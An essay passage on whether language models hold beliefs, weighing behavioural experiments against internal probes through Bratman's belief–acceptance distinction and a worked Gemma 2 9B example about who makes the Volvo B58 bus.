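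Friedman and Duede think that this work often starts at the wrong level. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan her whole case around it, without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does, fits with her other assumptions and applies to many subjects, much as a belief would. But it depends on practical stakes and does not carry over to other contexts, such as a private conversation with her husband. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe trained on true and false sentences is too coarse to detect this difference, and that we need to observe behaviour while varying the stakes and the evidence.

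Studying a network's internals has been compared with neuroscience. Somebody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would never discover flight. Researchers studying weakly electric fish used signals that covered the whole body, and found how the fish avoid jamming one another's electric fields. Watching the fish hunt then showed them that prey produce narrower signals, which led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

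For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend experiments like one by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and watched whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. The models then debated the question, read about it or faced attempts to persuade them. Afterwards, both their stated views and their choices had shifted significantly. Friedman and Duede note that researchers can report this result, and use it to decide when to trust a model, without claiming that the model has beliefs.

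Their argument works well against inferring belief from a probe trained in one setting, but it is weaker against internal evidence in general. A researcher can run the same probe while changing the stakes, first asking the model to assume a client's innocence for a legal exercise and later asking about the client outside the exercise. If the reading changes with the purpose of the conversation, it looks more like acceptance than belief. Such a test would be difficult to design, as Friedman and Duede say, but varying the context is mainly what distinguishes the two, and it helps as much with probes as with the model's answers.

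Some facts also can't be established by observing behaviour, however varied the contexts. The storing box knows its third bit in the possible-history sense, and someone who refused to open it could never find out. Friedman and Duede could reply that this does not matter to anyone who only wants to know whether to rely on the lamp. They accept that mechanistic research may produce important results, and object mainly to giving it the largest role. Chalmers includes inputs, outputs and surroundings among the facts to interpret. The two sides therefore disagree less about what evidence to collect than about what to do when the evidence conflicts.

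### A bus and an engine

Gekhman and colleagues give an example of such a conflict. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, and the recorded answer is Volvo Buses, though they also counted "Volvo" as correct. But B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives three of the scores for each candidate answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
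|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks three of them correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. The model therefore has perfect internal knowledge of who makes the bus by the definition in *Inside-Out*, but it would generate "BMW" about three times in four.

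The probe's result is less conclusive than the perfect score suggests. It gave Volvo Buses a probability of only 0.465, so every candidate was more likely wrong than right by its estimate. Both of its top answers also contain the word "Volvo", which is in the question. A probe that had learned only that companies often put their names on their products would have ranked the same two first. That pattern could not explain the probe's success at identifying who wrote a book, but it might explain this case. An observer could test for it with products whose names mention a company that did not make them.

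Someone applying possible-history knowledge would ask whether the activations would have been different if another company had built the bus and the training text had said so. A correct ranking for one bus does not show whether they would have been.

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions would not yet support calling the internal ranking a belief. The ranking is accurate here, but nobody has shown that the model uses it, and the model's usual answer is some evidence that it does not. Researchers could test this with an intervention. If they removed the information that the probe detects and the model then stopped accepting "Volvo Buses" when asked to check it, that would show that the model uses the information for at least one purpose.

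Chalmers suggests that a model whose answer depends on the prompt makes different judgements at different times, so he would probably not insist on a single verdict. On this view, Gemma may judge that BMW is the maker when it produces an answer, and judge otherwise when it checks one. Under his approach, the activations would also count as evidence of what Gemma has stored, provided that an intervention confirmed their role.

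Friedman and Duede would want to see what the model does in other settings before interpreting the probe. An observer could ask it who should service a fleet of B58 buses, or give it a purchasing tool and have it order a replacement door. If it contacted BMW every time, they would conclude that the probe's ranking did not predict its behaviour, and that a bus company should not let it order parts. If it contacted Volvo whenever the context made clear that the B58 was a bus, they would trust the model in those contexts but not assume it would do the same in others. The outward scores already hint that its behaviour varies with the setting, since it almost never generates "Volvo Buses" but assigns that answer a 98 per cent chance of being right when asked. It assigns BMW Group the same chance, so the company could not learn which of the two to call by asking the model to check an answer.
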